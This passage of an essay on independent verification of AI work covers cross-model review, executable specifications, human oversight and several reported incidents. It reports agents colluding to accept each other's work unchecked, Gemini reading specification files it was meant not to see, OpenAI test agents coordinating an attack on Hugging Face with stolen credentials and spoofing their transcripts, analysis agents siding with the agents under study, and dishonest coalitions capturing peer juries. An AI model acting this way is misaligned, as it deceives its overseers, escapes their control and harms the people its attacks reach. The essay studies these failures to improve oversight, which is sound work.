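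The best reviewer may also depend on the kind of work. On programs, Claude in a new session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 at most 37.2%, but on tutorials GPT-5.4 scored up to 42.1% and Claude 24.5%. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of outside models' false objections came from gaps in their own knowledge. In these cases, the models most often claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist.

The 14-point gain for the mixed pair may be an overestimate. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best run. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. The work was in Korean, but in the main run Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English. The program that matched findings to errors looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. When Song repeated the comparison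 on older public data, the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more errors, which is consistent with no difference.

Withholding the original request from the challenger raised the scores of the two Gemini models by 2 to 3 points but did not help GPT-5.4. Song did not test whether these gains could be due to chance. He suggests that a challenger with a list of requirements may check the list and overlook other problems. But a challenger without the request can't notice that the generator ignored part of it.

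Giving one model several roles is a cheaper alternative to using several models. In a small security audit of two software libraries, Song had three models take the perspectives of an attacker, a defender and a system architect. On average, 23% of findings overlapped when the same model took two roles, compared with 15% when two models took the same role. Changing either the role or the model therefore produced mostly different findings, but nobody checked how many were real flaws.

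### Rank, memory and rewards

A challenger that reads other verdicts before forming its own can lose its independence, even if it has a high rank. Song describes an earlier pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director examined a problem in turn. The later agents could see the earlier conclusions and agreed with them. Hiding those conclusions until each agent had recorded a verdict might have helped more than changing who reported to whom.

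Two agents that repeatedly check each other can also learn to be lenient. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), each of two agents checks a short program against its specification, then decides whether to accept the other's work. An agent may accept only after seeing the complete log of its partner's actions. *Sticky Collusion* counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept when neither could have received the full log. New agents reject in this situation, so acceptance is a habit the pair has developed.

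The agents earned points for each correct verdict on whether the partner had done the task properly. The partner's work was usually correct, so an agent could usually earn the points by accepting it without checking. Rewarding correct verdicts can therefore discourage checking when errors are rare. Requiring evidence for every acceptance, or planting more errors, would make blind approval less rewarding.

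The collusion persisted after the researchers removed the reward or replaced one of the agents. Removing a bad incentive may therefore not end collusion if the agents remember how they behaved under it. Since new agents reject by default, it is safer to clear both agents' memories and change the pairs regularly.

Instructions alone may not keep information from a challenger. In an experiment by Zietsman (2026), Google's Gemini was supposed to review programs without their specifications, but it found the specification files on the computer and read them. Zietsman had to repeat the test in a restricted environment. A challenger's permissions should prevent it from opening any file it must not see.

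### Why checking can be circular

A challenger can be separated in all these ways and still have nothing reliable to check against. Zietsman argues that a reviewer with only the code can compare the code with itself but not with what someone wanted it to do. Using a different model makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't solve this problem. In Zietsman's view, a specification does, because it states what the code should do.

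The proposed remedy is an executable specification, a set of examples that a program can run. For the image library, one example might be "Given an image of 300 bytes, when a program loads it, the library rejects it." The test then gives the same result whichever model wrote the code.

Zietsman tested the argument by planting one error in each of several short programs. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule, every time. The harder programs broke rules from particular professions. In one test, four systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon each reviewed five such programs five times.

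One program allowed a hospital to record the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, as the patient's main diagnosis. The official coding rules forbid this, but none of the 20 reviews noticed. Another program swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Gemini noticed the mistake in all five of its reviews, but Claude stated in all five of its reviews that the wrong values were the official rule.

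The executable specifications caught every error, but whoever wrote them knew what the errors were, so this result was almost guaranteed. The five programs were examples of what Zietsman expected models to miss, so the experiment shows that some rules are missing from several models' knowledge, but not how common such gaps are. Amazon's reviewer was also based on a Claude model, so the four systems came from only three model families.

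The claim of circularity is slightly too strong. Gemini had learned the fuel rule in training, so it could compare the code with something outside it. That kind of reference is unreliable, because nobody can easily tell which rules a model has learned. Even a sentence in ordinary language can supply the missing reference. In an earlier version of the experiment, comments in the programs stated the professional rules, and Zietsman removed them because they gave the reviewers a specification.

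Tools provide different references for checking a claim. A test compares a program's behaviour with an expected result, a proof checker compares each step of a proof with the rules of logic, and a written specification states what someone wants. Ghanem argues that the main weakness of tests and proof checkers is limited coverage, not a lack of independence. A tool that looks for crashes will miss a program that leaks private data without crashing. A proof about an operating system holds only if its assumptions about the hardware are right.

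Zietsman lists other faults that a specification may miss. Some appear only when the system runs, such as two processes changing the same file at once. Others concern the overall design, such as a half-finished move from one code structure to another. The specification may also be wrong, or contain the generator's own misunderstanding, as Kimi K3's tests did.

Combining an outside reference with a model can cover more than either alone. *VeriLoop* (2026) tests an automated research system on 16 project folders, seven of which contained defects such as bugs, contradictory numbers or unsupported conclusions. Fixed programs blocked five of the seven, one of them for an incidental reason. A separate model with read-only access to the files then found the other two, and all nine sound projects passed.

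The programs could also raise false objections. When the system treated every warning about a number as a reason to reject a project, it rejected two of the nine sound ones. The system worked better when the programs rejected projects only for clear faults and passed doubtful numbers to the model. However, the researchers had developed the programs using these same projects and have not measured how many defects the system would catch in new ones.

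### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents that should have had no contact with each other. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

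The investigators used analysis agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and these agents tended to side with the agents they were studying. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also used GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description to a private Hugging Face project. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it wrote that the account might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval "from the board".

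Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, notes that this board was the attackers' own message board. He compares the argument to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers approved the robbery. The original concern was correct but too mild, and the extra review weakened it further.

One analysis agent also overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Albergotti reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the contractor from Redwood Research, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". METR found no case of deliberate lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

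Some of the evidence was also false. The agents under investigation had worked out how to make a command in their transcripts appear to return a different result. In one test, a command to print "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found such alterations in over 7% of the transcripts. All were small and obvious, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to detect.

The investigators checked whether their collection of transcripts was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is useful because an agent that hid an action in its own transcript might still leave traces in someone else's records, but the protection is incomplete because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

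Judged by the three conditions in IEEE 1012, the investigation was only partly independent:

- Technically, the investigators had not built the system and formed their own view of the incident, but they depended on one of the models involved to analyse it.
- Managerially, OpenAI set the dates and the parties agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report.
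- Financially, METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the $400,000 worth of AI analysis free of charge. METR also said that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

METR stated publicly that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said so. Outsiders still have to trust METR on this, but such a statement would make it harder for a company to secretly remove an important finding.

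METR stands by its conclusions and considers it very valuable to involve outside researchers early. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set and invited METR's investigators back. The investigators received the agents' original reasoning, which outsiders rarely see, and could question nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR also says it could not have completed an investigation of this size in the available time without AI.

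### Who sits on the jury?

METR's analysts sided with the agents they were studying, apparently without planning to. A group of agents can also take over the adjudication deliberately. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), Google DeepMind's paper *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* studied this in a simulated community of 100 agents, most of which used versions of Gemini 4. The agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean and added their proofs to a shared library.

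Without enforcement, 44% to 50% of the proofs were fraudulent. When the agents could investigate and punish each other, they removed every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agents, although nobody had told them to monitor each other.

When dishonest agents formed a coalition of about half the community, however, they could take over the peer juries, which consisted of ordinary members, and use them to expel honest agents. Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents resisted the coalition better.

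A coalition's chance of controlling a jury rises sharply with its size. Suppose a jury has 11 members and decides by majority. If each juror has a 30% chance of belonging to the coalition, the coalition controls the jury about 8% of the time. At 50%, it controls half the juries. Each expulsion of an honest agent also makes the next one easier. If 50 of the 100 agents are dishonest and they expel ten honest ones, their share rises to 56%, and they control the next jury about 65% of the time.

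A separate jury avoids this spiral because expelling members of the community doesn't change who judges them. But if a coalition controls how jurors are chosen, it also controls the verdicts. The jury also protects the community only if the jurors are honest. For claims like these, an outside reference such as a proof checker would be a stronger protection, because its verdict doesn't depend on how many agents support the proof.

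### Which decisions belong to people?

Ghanem would leave much of the checking to machines. For example, software that tries random inputs in an isolated environment could run without supervision, because its mistakes do little harm and a crash is easy to recognise. But a change to login code would need a person's approval. The right level of supervision depends on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, how fast the decision must be, whether a reliable independent check exists and whether an attacker could influence the evidence.

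Ghanem reserves three functions for people:

- They decide what the system is supposed to do. A challenger can show that a program breaks its specification, but the people the system serves have the right to decide whether the specification is what they want.
- They answer for the results. Current law and guidance place responsibility for an AI system on people and organisations, not on the system.
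- They can stop the system from outside. If an attacker has compromised the model that every component uses, none of the internal checks is trustworthy. An independent program can trigger the stop, but a person has to decide when it should.

People would approve changes to the specification and to the limits on what agents may do. They would also decide whether to accept a remaining risk, replace a model or disable a safeguard, and when to close an incident. They would not need to approve every action.

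These arguments are more about authority than accuracy. The owner of a specification has the right to make a decision even if it is a poor one. The argument about responsibility also depends on current law, as Ghanem accepts, and a country could change that law.

One objection is that people share biases too. They learn from the same textbooks, and the 27 students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made overlapping mistakes although they worked separately. Ghanem replies that what matters is whether a person misses the same errors as the generator, not whether people resemble each other. People and models learn in different ways, so their errors should overlap less than those of two similar models.

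The reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Ghanem cites a study in which altered images that reliably fool image classifiers affected people much less, and only when they had very little time to look. That doesn't show that people and language models make different mistakes about code or science. Language models learn largely from human writing, so they may well repeat common human misconceptions. A team would need to measure how much its reviewers' mistakes overlap with the model's on its own kind of work.

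Ghanem also accepts that people easily lose whatever independence they have. In a controlled study by Perry and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Other research has found that even experts stop checking a machine carefully when it is usually right.

Human reviewers need protections similar to those for an AI challenger. A person should record a judgement before seeing the machine's verdict, just as an opposing agent should not see the generator's reasoning. People also need enough time, regular practice without AI, and occasional planted errors to keep them alert. In earlier experiments, Buçinca and colleagues found that forming a judgement first reduces over-reliance on a machine, but nobody has measured how much it lowers the overlap between a reviewer's errors and an AI generator's.

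Requiring more human approvals can make oversight worse, because a reviewer who has to approve hundreds of actions a day may start approving them without checking. Ghanem predicts that careful checks of a random sample would catch more errors, provided the system can undo its mistakes, but this too is untested. A long run of approvals is an easily measured warning sign. If a machine is wrong 5% of the time and its reviewer has approved 1,000 decisions in a row, the reviewer has probably stopped checking.
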